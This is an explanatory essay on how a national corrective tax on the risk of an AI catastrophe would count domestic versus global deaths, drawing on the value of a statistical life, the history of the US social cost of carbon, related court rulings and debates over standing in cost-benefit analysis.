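# Counting domestic or global deaths in a national tax on AI catastrophe risk

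## What the tax would charge for, and the two choices that set its size

A corrective tax is set equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to people other than those who choose it. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for such taxes in 1920. Carbon taxes are the best-known example. Researchers have begun to ask whether governments should tax AI developers in this way, and the harms they consider include a catastrophe that would kill people on a vast scale. Because such a catastrophe would cross borders but taxes are national, a country taxing developers for this risk would have to decide whether to count only its own dead or everyone's, and what money value to put on a foreign life.

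Suppose a company in the United States is about to start a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model, and the run adds a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. More than 8 billion people are alive, so the run adds more than 8,000 expected deaths (the number of people who would die multiplied by the chance of extinction). About 340 of those are American. If the US government taxes the run for these deaths, a tax that counts everyone is from about 4 to more than 20 times as large as one that counts only Americans, depending on the value the government assigns to a foreign life.

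### The harm to be priced

A corrective tax should equal the marginal external cost, which is the expected harm to others from one more unit of the taxed activity, in this case frontier AI development. A developer deciding whether to start a training run weighs its expected revenue against the cost of chips, electricity and wages, and leaves out the chance of killing strangers unless someone puts a price on it. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of possible AI taxes, Faivre and Cen (2026) describe catastrophic risk as this kind of external cost. They write that firms keep the private gains of frontier development, while the risk spreads across society and future generations and plays no part in decisions about release and scaling.

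Courts could in principle do the same job by making developers pay for damage afterwards, but an article in Lawfare explains why this fails for very large disasters. No single AI firm is likely to have enough money to cover them, so its liability stops at what it can pay and the victims bear the rest of the loss. After an extinction there would be no court or plaintiff, so a charge for that risk has to come before the event.

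A carbon tax is fairly simple to apply because a thousand motorists do roughly a thousand times the harm of one. A commenter on *Data Taxation*, a proposal for slowing AI progress posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that AI is different because the first company to train a model of a new generation advances the frontier, and a company that later trains a similar or weaker model adds less risk. A training run's marginal risk is therefore the difference in the probability of catastrophe between the world with the run and the world without it. If a rival would have trained much the same model a few months later, that difference may be small even though the model is dangerous.

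Nobody can measure the probability directly, and Faivre and Cen call both it and the expected harm "inherently speculative". One in a million is a convenient assumption because the charge is proportional to the risk as long as the risk is small, so a run that added ten times the risk would carry ten times the charge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, would make the tax on training runs rise more than proportionally with model size, computing power and data, because he thinks the largest runs are the most dangerous.

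Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that a tax on computing power is about as bad as a tax can be by the usual standards of public finance, such as its effect on output. This is a reasonable objection to a broad tax on computing, most of which threatens nobody. It is weaker against a charge on only the runs that add to the risk of mass death, because lives are then at stake as well as output. Still, a full accounting would subtract from the charge any benefits that a run brings to people who do not pay for them, and the charge discussed here covers only the deaths.

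### From expected deaths to dollars

To turn expected deaths into money, regulators use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. It is not the price of a particular person's life. Economists infer the VSL from wages or surveys. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year, and employers have to pay $1,420 a year more to fill it. Among 10,000 workers in the riskier job, one more will die each year on average, and together they receive an extra $14.2 million, so the VSL is $14.2 million. A survey might instead ask people what they would pay for a safer road that cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. An average answer of $142 gives the same VSL, because 100,000 such payments total $14.2 million and prevent one death on average.

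The wage premium and the survey answer are invented, but the total is real. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, web page updated March 2026) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The method dates from the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013*, which set the value at $9.1 million for 2012. The figure has since risen with prices and real incomes, so part of the increase rests on the view that people pay more for safety as they grow richer. Applied across countries, the same view gives a lower value to a life in a poorer country.

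Gilson (2026) gives a lower figure, $10 million, as the VSL that the federal government generally uses. The article is about Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who has used the VSL to estimate how much the United States should spend on reducing AI risk. Using the Department of Transportation's figure instead of $10 million raises a charge for domestic deaths alone by about 40 percent.

The VSL is a rate for small risks, so it does not work for near-certain death. At $14.2 million, a one-in-a-million risk comes to $14.20 per person, which almost any American could pay to avoid it. A 1 percent risk comes to $142,000, well above the $86,000 that Gilson gives for US output per person. Near-certain death comes to almost $14.2 million, which most people do not have and could not borrow, and many would refuse any amount offered in return for dying. The VSL can therefore price the run in the example,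 but not a project that would probably kill everyone. It would also mislead a government that applied it run by run without tracking the total risk, since ten thousand such runs add up to a risk of about 1 percent. And because the wage evidence comes from risks that kill people one at a time, such as accidents at work, it leaves out whatever people would pay for the survival of humanity as such.

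### The charge formula

Put together, these parts give the charge for a run:

**charge = added probability of catastrophe × the sum over countries of (deaths × weight × value per life)**

"Deaths" means the number of people the catastrophe would kill in each country. The weight is how much the taxing government counts each country's deaths, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (in full). The value per life is the money value of one death in that country. Safety regulators and carbon economists already use these ingredients, but no agency has adopted them for a tax on AI.

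A domestic charge counts only expected deaths in the taxing country's own population, giving foreign deaths a weight of 0, while a global charge gives every expected death a weight of 1. Economists discuss this choice as a matter of standing, meaning whose gains and losses count in a cost-benefit analysis. A government might also give foreign deaths a weight between 0 and 1, for instance because it expects other countries to restrain their own developers in return.

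The tax can use either an income-adjusted or a uniform value per life. An income-adjusted value rises and falls with average income in the country where the person lives. A uniform value is the same for every country and can be either the taxing country's own value or a world average.

A hypothetical world of two countries shows how the two choices change the tax. The taxing country has 100 million people and a VSL of $10 million. The other has 900 million people, an average income one-fifth as high and a VSL of $2 million. A run adds a one-in-a-million chance that everybody dies, or 100 expected deaths at home and 900 abroad.

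| Rule | Deaths at home | Deaths abroad | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 100 × 1 × $10 million | 900 × 0 | $1 billion |
| Global, income-adjusted values | 100 × 1 × $10 million | 900 × 1 × $2 million | $2.8 billion |
| Global, uniform at the taxing country's own value | 100 × 1 × $10 million | 900 × 1 × $10 million | $10 billion |

The domestic rule gives foreign deaths zero weight, so the value assigned to a foreign life does not affect the charge. Once foreign deaths count, the choice of that value changes the charge more than the decision to count them did.

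These differences can change what a developer does. Suppose extra testing would cost $1.2 billion and halve the added risk. Under the domestic charge, testing would save the developer $500 million in tax, so a developer that cares only about profit would skip it. Under either global charge, testing would be worthwhile, because it would save $1.4 billion in tax with income-adjusted values and $5 billion with the uniform value. The testing would prevent 50 expected deaths at home and 450 abroad. Whether the taxing country is right to let the developer skip it depends on whether the deaths abroad should count.

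The formula counts only deaths among people alive at the time of the catastrophe. It omits injuries, lost property and the generations who would never be born. It also omits the fear and precautions that, as Faivre and Cen mention, the possibility of catastrophe imposes on society even if nothing happens.

### Where policy stands

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have proposed a tax rate based on the risk of an AI catastrophe. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts 34 other proposals into taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and their products, and automation, along with general reforms such as a wealth tax. None of them is named after catastrophe risk.

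In June 2026, Virginia lawmakers approved a corrective tax of a kind, a surtax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on electricity used in data centers, capped at $600 million a year for two years. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes it as a Pigouvian tax on harms concentrated in the region. The same budget kept a sales-tax exemption for data-center equipment that costs the state roughly three times as much as the surtax can raise.

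Members of Congress have proposed such taxes mostly out of concern for jobs and local resources. Representative Andrea Salinas's H.R. 10102 would charge data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Senator Ron Wyden favors a tax on the gross receipts of data-center operators. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggested a "low single-digit rate" and cited higher energy prices, drained resources and upheaval in the workforce as reasons for the tax. Wyden published draft text in October, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

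Representative Greg Casar's H.R. 10044 is the bill closest in form to a risk-based tax. It would take 2 percent of the value of tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, or 3 percent of revenue from AI services, whichever yields more. Both rates would rise with unemployment, as Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. A legislature could tie a rate to catastrophe risk in the same way, but unlike the unemployment rate, which the government publishes every month, the chance that AI kills everyone has no published government estimate.

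Proposals abroad look similar. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) found that the levies proposed by companies, US lawmakers and members of Parliament aimed to make up for lost jobs and were extremely vague.

Legislators have addressed catastrophic AI risk through rules rather than taxes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and a federal draft would add penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These fines apply only when a developer breaks a rule, so a developer that complies pays nothing, however much risk its next model adds.

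Academic proposals come closer, but they don't set a rate either. The law professor Yonathan Arbel, in *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, calls for corrective taxes that make firms bear the external harms of unsafe AI development. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists electricity, carbon emissions and the number of computing operations as things a Pigouvian tax on AI might cover. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing windfall or excess profits to address the dangers of very large models, including catastrophe, but they acknowledge that such taxes do not price particular harms at the margin. A windfall tax would apply to a careful, lucrative training run but not to a reckless one that lost money. Faivre and Cen also warn that firms may treat any tax as a license to continue, which they consider especially concerning where harm is irreversible, as with unsafe AI development.

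A government could estimate the cost of the risk without taxing it. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Such an official estimate would give a tax authority the probability and the death toll, but the government would still have to choose the weights and the values per life.

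## Domestic and global damages in US carbon-cost policy

Since 2008, US agencies have made opposite decisions about how much weight to give harm abroad when they price carbon dioxide. The price they use is the social cost of carbon (SCC), the monetary value of the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide, counted for either one country or the world. A carbon tax set at the SCC would be a corrective tax, but Congress has never passed one, so agencies have used the SCC mainly to judge whether regulations are worth their cost.

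| Where the value appeared | Whose damage counts | Value per metric ton |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-economy rule for 2011 models | US and global, side by side | $2 and $33 |
| Interagency group, 2010 | Global | $21 (3 percent discount rate) |
| EPA power-plant rule, 2019 | US | $1 (7 percent) to $8 (3 percent) |
| Interagency group, 2021 | Global | $51 (3 percent) |
| EPA, 2023 | Global | $190 (2 percent) |
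| Federal policy since 2025 | US, where a statute requires any analysis | None |

Much of the spread in these values comes from the discount rate, which economists use to express future damage in today's money. The rate has a large effect because a ton of carbon dioxide does harm for centuries. Damage of $100 a century from now counts as about $5 today at a rate of 3 percent a year, and 12 cents at 7 percent. The values are also in dollars of different years, but inflation explains little of the spread.

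The rest comes from better models and from the choice between domestic and global damage. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of that choice in *Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* by comparing two official values that used the same models and the same 3 percent discount rate. The value was $7 a ton counting only US damage and $51 a ton, or 7.3 times as much, counting global damage.

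The discount rate would matter much less for an AI charge than for a carbon charge if the feared catastrophe were close. A death five years away is discounted by about 9 percent at a 2 percent rate and 29 percent at a 7 percent rate. The question of whose deaths count would then be a far larger part of the disagreement than it is for carbon.

### The domestic default

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, set the default in 2003 in guidance called Circular A-4. It asked agencies to focus on effects that "accrue to citizens and residents of the United States". Agencies could also study effects abroad, but these "should be reported separately" (quoted in Gayer and Viscusi, 2016, *Determining the Proper Scope of Climate Change Policy Benefits*). The main calculation therefore includes an American living in Paris and a French citizen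 living in Ohio, but not a French citizen living in Paris.

This matched what agencies had long done. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restricted asbestos products in 1989, it left out the costs to foreign countries, and a Canadian mining company objected. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled that EPA did not have to consider effects on people outside the United States, because the statute listed the national economy as a factor to consider and did not mention international concerns. Gayer and Viscusi knew of only one analysis before the carbon rules that had counted foreign benefits, a 1980 Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of uranium milling that included health effects in Canada and Mexico. The commission also calculated effects in Europe and Asia but did not add them to the benefits.

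Agencies began putting a dollar value on carbon emissions after another appeals court threw out a fuel-economy rule that had given them none. The court accepted that estimates varied widely, but held that the value was "certainly not zero". Each agency then chose its own values. The Department of Transportation assumed $7 for US damage in a 2008 proposal, then used $2 for US damage and $33 for global damage in its rule for model-year 2011 vehicles. The Department of Energy used a domestic range of $0 to $20, and EPA published preliminary global values of $40 and $68.

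### The 2010 switch and the US share

The Obama administration convened a group of agencies to agree on one set of values for the social cost of carbon. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) used global damages, while acknowledging that Circular A-4 required a domestic analysis and made an international one optional. The group gave two reasons. First, greenhouse gases emitted in the United States do damage around the world, so a price that reflects the damage must include all of it. Second, even if the United States cut its own emissions to zero, substantial warming would follow unless other countries acted too.

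The first reason explains why a global value is the right price from the world's point of view, but it does not settle whether a US agency should take that point of view. Gayer and Viscusi observe that EPA had never counted harm to foreigners in full for mercury or sulfur dioxide, which also cross borders. The second reason supports a global value only to the extent that US limits on emissions lead other governments to limit theirs.

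The group also told agencies how to calculate a domestic value. Its global figures came from three integrated assessment models, computer models that convert emissions into warming, warming into economic damage, and a stream of future damage into a single present value. Only one, FUND, produced usable US figures. In FUND, at discount rates of 2.5 or 3 percent, the US share of the global benefit from cutting emissions averaged 7 to 10 percent across the group's scenarios.

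The second method assumed that warming reduces every country's output by the same fraction. Under that assumption, the US share of global damage equals the US share of world output, which was about 23 percent in 2008, so the method needed no climate model.

The group combined the two results and told agencies to report domestic damage as 7 to 23 percent of the global value. With the central global figure of $21 a ton, that range gives a domestic value of roughly $1.50 to $4.90. The group called the percentages "approximate, provisional, and highly speculative". It saw no reason why the US share should stay constant over time, and it warned that FUND omitted ways damage elsewhere could reach the United States, such as migration and political instability.

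The second method also applies to an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, though the carbon literature does not discuss AI. If the value per life is proportional to a country's average income, the total value of the country's lives is proportional to its output. The US share of the global charge is then its share of world output, and the global charge is about four times the domestic one. If every life has the same value, the US share is its share of world population, about 4 percent, and the global charge is more than 20 times the domestic one. The method assumes that all countries suffer equal proportional losses, which is exactly true for extinction but doubtful for warming, because warming hurts hot countries more than cold ones.

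### What the switch did to actual rules

In 2014 EPA proposed to limit carbon dioxide from existing power plants under what became the Clean Power Plan. It estimated climate benefits of $30 billion in 2030, against compliance costs of $7.3 billion. Gayer and Viscusi applied the interagency group's percentages and found domestic climate benefits of $2.1 billion to $6.9 billion. The proposal's climate benefits therefore exceeded its compliance costs when counted globally, but not when only domestic benefits were counted.

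However, cutting coal use also cuts soot and smog, and EPA claimed health benefits from cleaner air that were large enough to justify the proposal whichever carbon value the agency used. Gayer and Viscusi's other examples follow the same pattern.

| Rule | Global climate benefits | Domestic climate benefits | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants (2014 proposal, year 2030) | $30 billion | $2.1–6.9 billion | Costs of $7.3 billion |
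| Cars and light trucks (Department of Transportation analysis) | $45.6 billion | $3.2–10.7 billion | Costs of $132.1 billion |
| Clothes dryers | $0.09–1.49 billion | $0.01–0.34 billion | Consumer savings of $3.01 billion |
| Room air conditioners | $0.08–1.16 billion | $0.01–0.27 billion | Consumer savings of $1.47 billion |
| Light bulbs | $0–16.3 billion | $0–3.8 billion | Consumer savings of $64.2 billion |

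Even when EPA and the Department of Transportation counted global climate benefits, those benefits were too small to justify the car rule on their own. Most of the rule's claimed benefits were savings to drivers, and most of those claimed for appliance and light bulb rules were lower electricity bills. Gayer and Viscusi, who favor a domestic focus, suggest that larger global figures may help agencies win political support for such rules by presenting them as climate policy, and that these figures could still affect later decisions. They also complain that agencies stopped publishing domestic figures, although Circular A-4 called for them.

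A tax would be much more sensitive than a regulation to the choice between domestic and global damages. A regulation either passes or fails a cost-benefit test, and its other benefits can be enough for it to pass. The rate of a corrective tax changes in proportion to the damage it counts. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the domestic value of $7 a ton implies a tax of about 6 cents a gallon, and the global value of $51 implies about 45 cents. The choice would affect an AI developer's tax just as directly, because a charge for expected deaths doesn't include other benefits such as fuel savings or cleaner air.

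### To domestic values and back

In 2017 President Trump disbanded the interagency group, withdrew its estimates and told agencies to follow the 2003 circular. EPA kept using similar models but counted only US damage and discounted it at 3 and 7 percent. *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the resulting values for a 2019 power-plant rule as $8 a ton at 3 percent and $1 at 7 percent. Counting only US damage explains most of the drop to $8, and the 7 percent rate explains the further drop to $1. These lower values helped the administration justify repealing or loosening earlier rules.

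President Biden revived the group in 2021, and it brought back its last global estimates, adjusted for inflation, which made the value $51 for a ton emitted in 2020. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) replaced the old models and raised the central value to $190. The discount rate again accounted for much of the change. According to Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*, EPA's value for the same ton is $120 at a 2.5 percent rate, $190 at 2 percent and $340 at 1.5 percent.

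In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget also replaced the 2003 circular. The new version recommended global estimates for greenhouse gases and broadened the set of foreign effects that an agency could treat as relevant. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, these included effects on US strategic interests, and an agency that did a global analysis was supposed to add a separate one for US citizens and residents unless it had no practical and reasonably accurate way to separate the effects.

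Fraas and colleagues had urged EPA that year to publish both figures routinely. Readers could then see who gains from a rule, and a new administration could change the emphasis without discarding the analysis. The same advice would suit an AI tax. If the tax authority published expected deaths by country along with the rate, a later government that wanted a different scope could quickly recalculate the tax.

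### Newer estimates of US damage

The range of 7 to 23 percent was a stopgap, and researchers have since estimated national damage directly. In *Country-level social cost of carbon* (2018), Katharine Ricke and colleagues combined climate projections with statistical estimates of how temperature affects economic growth in each country. Their median global value was $417 a ton. India bore the largest share at $86, and the United States came second at $48, or about 12 percent. The likely range for the US figure was $1 to $118.

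EPA's 2023 report included figures for damage occurring physically within the United States, but the agency warned that they covered only some kinds of damage, left out effects that spill over from abroad, and did not measure the full benefit to US citizens and residents. Fraas and colleagues argued that these limitations did not justify relying on global values alone, because EPA had built its global totals by adding up regional and national estimates with the same gaps.

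*Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by EPA economists in their own names, has since brought the US evidence together. It first reports results from three models that add up separate kinds of damage. They put the US damage from a ton emitted in 2030 at $21, $24 and $36. EPA's global value for that year is $230, so the US share would be 9 to 16 percent. The 16 percent figure is probably too high, because the model that gives $36 covers more kinds of US damage than the models behind the global total.

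These figures are largely the value placed on deaths. In the model that gives $24, only about $2 is damage to goods and services with a market price. The model covers crops, energy use, coastal property and deaths from temperature and rising seas, so nearly all of the other $22 is the value of lost lives. Calculating the global SCC therefore already requires a value for foreign lives, which EPA adjusted for income.

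Other studies estimate how temperature affects a country's total output, rather than estimating each category of damage separately. Kopits and colleagues ran eight such studies through the same projections of population, growth and warming. Seven implied US damage of $10 to $65 a ton. The eighth implied $1,000 because it assumes that a hot year leaves output permanently lower than it would have been, so the losses from lasting warming grow every year. The other seven assume that the economy recovers at least partly, and even a slow recovery sharply reduces the damage.

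Total output leaves out the value of lost lives, so Kopits and colleagues then added deaths from temperature and wildfire smoke, which raised the range from $10–$65 to $46–$99. These are the highest of their main US estimates, and they exceed the global value that the government used in 2010, even after adjusting for inflation. Dividing them by EPA's $230 would not give a US share, because EPA did not use the output studies to estimate damage in the rest of the world.

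Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig reached much higher numbers in a 2024 working paper, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*. They measured how output changes when the whole planet is unusually warm, because they argue that global temperature is more closely tied to extreme weather. Most studies instead compare a country's output in its own hotter and cooler years. Bilal and Känzig estimated a global cost of more than $1,000 a ton and a domestic cost to the United States of about $200. On these estimates the US share is still around 20 percent, but a government that counted only domestic damages would price carbon slightly above EPA's global value of $190.

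Kopits and colleagues left this paper out of their comparison. A study of global temperature has only one planet to observe, so it must rely on changes over time. They object that this makes it harder to control for other things that changed in the same years. The economic harm from an oil shock or a financial crisis during a warm spell, for example, could be mistaken for an effect of the heat. This objection is a reason to treat the $200 estimate with caution and, for now, to prefer the $46 to $99 range as a guide to US damage.

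### What the courts have decided

Three sets of rulings bear on the choice between counting domestic and global carbon damages. In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), manufacturers challenged efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators, partly because the department had counted benefits worldwide but costs only at home. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the standards. It reasoned that the department could reasonably consider the effects abroad of saving energy in the United States, and that the manufacturers had not identified any foreign costs the department had missed.

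In *California v. Bernhardt* (2020), a federal district court in California struck down the Bureau of Land Management's repeal of limits on methane leaks from oil and gas wells on public land. The bureau had used a domestic cost of methane, which made the benefits of the limits look small. The court found that the bureau had departed from the best available science, in part because damage abroad can in turn harm Americans, and that a president could not change the state of the science by withdrawing the interagency group's estimates. The Institute for Policy Integrity, a think tank at New York University that supports global values, cites the ruling as a rejection of the domestic approach.

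The court objected to the bureau's number largely because it measured harm to the United States poorly, and it might have accepted a better domestic estimate that included spillovers from abroad. *Zero Zone* allows an agency to count foreign benefits but does not require it to, and the asbestos ruling of 1991 supports the same conclusion.

Two groups of states, led by Louisiana and Missouri, sued over the global values that the Biden administration restored in 2021. A district judge in Louisiana blocked their use in February 2022, but an appeals court suspended his order a month later and the Supreme Court let the suspension stand. Both suits failed on appeal, Missouri's in 2022 and Louisiana's in 2023, because the states lacked standing to sue. Legal standing, unlike standing in cost-benefit analysis, requires an injury that a court can remedy. The courts held that a number in a guidance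 document had not yet injured the states, and that any harm would come from later rules, which the states could challenge one by one. Neither appeals court decided whether the global values were lawful.

All these cases concern agencies, which have to follow their statutes and give reasons for their decisions. Congress could avoid most of this litigation by stating in the tax law whose deaths an AI charge should count. If it let an agency set the rate without specifying this, a court would probably review the agency's choice.

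### From domestic values to no value

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump disbanded the interagency group again and withdrew everything it had issued. OMB reinstated the 2003 circular in February. In May, Jeffrey Bossert Clark, then acting head of the OMB office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark 2025). He instructed agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and to look only at domestic effects unless the law demands more. Under the guidance, even an agency that has to estimate the quantity of emissions "should not monetize the impacts".

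Clark's stated reason in the memo was uncertainty about future population, economic growth, technology and discount rates, and about whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. If an appeals court required a monetary value anyway, agencies were to ask the Justice Department about nonacquiescence, which means declining to follow an appeals court's reading of the law in other cases.

In an essay for Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, an economist who worked on the Biden administration's carbon-cost estimates writes that Trump may have the better argument about whether to use such estimates at all. The economist considers climate change a huge risk but thinks nobody can meaningfully express the benefits of cutting emissions in money. A regulator who agrees can still set an emissions limit on other grounds, but a tax authority needs a number to set a rate. Anyone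 who finds the probability of an AI catastrophe too uncertain to price therefore has an argument for safety rules and against a corrective tax.

EPA applied the new policy in February 2026, when it repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and rescinded the endangerment finding, its 2009 determination that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding had obliged the agency to regulate emissions from vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares the official analyses of the repeal with those of the 2024 standards it undid. EPA expected the repeal to add 8.3 billion tons of greenhouse gases, in carbon dioxide equivalent, by 2055 and assigned no monetary value to the damage.

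EPA's 2026 estimates for the repeal ranged from a net cost of $180 billion in the worst of four scenarios to a net gain of $920 billion in the best. The two 2024 analyses had found net benefits of $2 trillion and $280 billion from keeping the standards. Besides treating carbon differently, EPA in 2026 left out the health effects of dirtier air and, in two scenarios, ignored fuel costs after two and a half years. *Inside EPA's analysis for killing the endangerment finding* (Chemnick 2025) reported that the draft in effect valued climate damage at zero, where the Biden administration had estimated $150 billion a year for the rule on light- and medium-duty vehicles alone.

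A rough calculation, multiplying tons by dollars without discounting or adjusting for inflation, shows how much the missing number matters. At the first Trump administration's value of $7 a ton, the extra emissions would do about $58 billion of damage, which would barely reduce the net benefit in EPA's most favorable scenario. At the comparable global value of $51, the damage would be about $420 billion, and that scenario would still show a net benefit. At the 2023 value of $190, it would be almost $1.6 trillion, enough to turn all four scenarios into net costs. Separate modeling described in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing the standards for light-duty vehicles would cost more than $800 billion over 25 years.

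EPA justified the repeal mainly by arguing that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicles to protect the global climate. It added that the standards were futile because they "cannot have any material impact on global climate change concerns." In 2010, the interagency group had started from nearly the same fact, that the United States cannot solve the problem alone, but concluded that the country should count global damage and press others to act.

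The argument that small emissions cuts are futile fails as a claim about costs and benefits. US vehicles produced about 4 percent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2005. Removing a small part of that would not visibly change the climate, but each ton avoided prevents some damage, and the social cost of carbon (SCC) measures that damage. A version of the argument has more force for AI, because canceling a training run may barely lower the risk if a rival soon trains a similar model. In that case, the charge for the run should be small, whether it counts domestic or global deaths.

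The repeal is now before the courts. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program lists four petitions filed in February and March 2026 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The petitioners include health groups, 18 young people, an electric transport association, and a coalition of 24 states and a dozen cities and counties. In April, 24 state attorneys general and a group of environmental and health organizations also asked EPA to reconsider, arguing that the final rule relied on technical analysis done after public comment had closed.

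If the judges accept EPA's reading of the Clean Air Act, later administrations will be unable to regulate greenhouse gases under it, and the SCC will lose its most important federal use. Some states still use an SCC, and Resources for the Future's *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis* explains to their officials how to apply EPA's $190. The D.C. Circuit may never decide whose damage counts, because it can decide the case on EPA's legal authority, and EPA said its draft did not rely on the cost-benefit analysis to justify the repeal.

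## Whose deaths should count

US courts have ruled on what particular agencies may count, and administrations have reversed one another's policies, but neither settles whether a government ought to count foreign deaths. In *The Issue of Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Whittington and MacRae (1986) complained that economists paid too little attention to whose benefits they counted, and named foreigners, illegal aliens, fetuses and criminals as problem cases. In *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022) still found that most government agencies offer only "permissive or vague guidance".

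### Standing, scope and altruism

A person has standing in a cost-benefit analysis if the analyst adds that person's own gains and losses to the total. Analysts usually measure them by what the person would pay to get the gain or avoid the loss. Standing differs from scope, which is the set of effects the analyst lists, and from altruism, which is the concern someone with standing feels for someone else.

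Suppose a training run in California adds a one-in-a-million risk of death for a teacher in Toronto, who would pay $8 to avoid it. If the US government gives her standing, it adds $8 to the charge for the run. If it does not, it can still add the $2 that her brother in Detroit would pay to protect her, because that counts as part of his welfare. A Canadian whom no American would pay to protect then adds nothing to the charge. The government could also report the risk to her separately, as Circular A-4 asks agencies to do with effects abroad, and add neither sum to the charge, which would include her death in the scope of the analysis without giving her standing.

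Rowell (2015), in *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change*, separates the two ideas with a grid that sets whose preferences count against where the effects occur. Applied to deaths from an AI catastrophe, its four basic cells are these:

| | Deaths in the United States | Deaths abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Americans' preferences | What Americans would pay to cut their own risk | What Americans would pay to cut foreigners' risk |
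| Foreigners' preferences | What foreigners would pay to cut Americans' risk | What foreigners would pay to cut their own risk |

A domestic charge uses only the upper left cell. A global charge with income-adjusted values adds the lower right cell. A government could instead add the upper right cell. Only Americans would still have standing, but foreign deaths would receive a weight based on Americans' concern for foreigners.

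Officials often don't say in their documents which of these they mean. The SCC was $37 a ton when Rowell wrote. That figure could represent what the whole world would pay to avoid the damage, or what Americans alone would pay if they minded harm to foreigners as much as the foreigners themselves did. The interagency group that set the figure never explained which it meant. The difference can matter in law, because a statute might let an agency consider effects abroad without letting it add up foreigners' preferences.

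Americans may also want to protect foreigners for selfish reasons, and Rowell mentions trading partners and vacation plans. These reasons don't apply to a catastrophe that kills everyone, because no Americans would be left to trade or travel. In that case, the only remaining reason is concern for the foreigners themselves.

### Hard cases

Circular A-4's rule of counting citizens and residents makes it clear whether most people count, and the unclear cases barely change a domestic charge. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction means 340 expected deaths among US residents, whatever their citizenship. Adding the several million citizens who live abroad would raise this figure by a few percent at most. Leaving out undocumented residents, whose standing Boardman and colleagues treat as an open question, would lower it by a few percent.

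Visitors are a harder case. On a literal reading, a French tourist in New York has no standing because she is neither a citizen nor a resident, although an American tourist in Paris does. An assessment of a hotel fire code would then count the benefit of sprinklers only to the American guests. People who die trying to enter the country are harder still. *The Net Benefits and Residual Cost from US Border Management*, which applies the VSL to the deaths of foreign nationals, warns that deciding who has standing "may be offensive to some".

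For a local hazard such as a fire, officials can avoid the absurdity by counting whoever is in the building. Counting by location doesn't help with extinction, because everyone faces the same risk wherever they are. Suppose a woman moves from Windsor, Ontario, across the river to Detroit. Her chance of dying because of the run is one in a million before and after the move, but at a VSL of $14.2 million, the US domestic charge for the run rises by $14.20 when she becomes a resident. People near the source of most pollutants breathe more of them, so a national border at least roughly follows the harm. For extinction, the border only separates a country's members from everyone else, so a case for the domestic charge has to rest on what a government owes its members.

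Future people raise a different problem. If the catastrophe came 20 years after the run, many of the dead would be people not yet born. Crespi (2011), in *The Fatal Flaw of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argues that any public policy eventually changes the identity of everyone in later generations, because a small change in when couples meet or conceive is enough to produce different children. Crespi concludes that cost-benefit analysis, as agencies now practice it, is essentially irrelevant to the choices they face.

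That conclusion is too strong for a charge on expected deaths, which depends on how many people will be alive, not on who they are. An official can forecast the number of Americans in 2046 without knowing which children will be American. But the forecast depends on policy. If the United States admitted 20 million more immigrants by then, 20 expected deaths would count as domestic instead of foreign, even though nobody's risk had changed.

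Counting harm to future Americans also weakens the idea that standing belongs to those who vote and pay. Future Americans do neither today, yet the SCC that Rowell examined included damage up to 2300. Whittington and MacRae note that people who cannot express preferences may still have standing if an analyst counts their welfare or someone else represents them. That reasoning could cover foreigners too. Gayer and Viscusi draw the opposite lesson from the same parallel. They compare giving foreigners full weight with the near-zero discount rate that economist Nicholas Stern used to give future generations full weight, and regard both as departures from a focus on benefits to current citizens.

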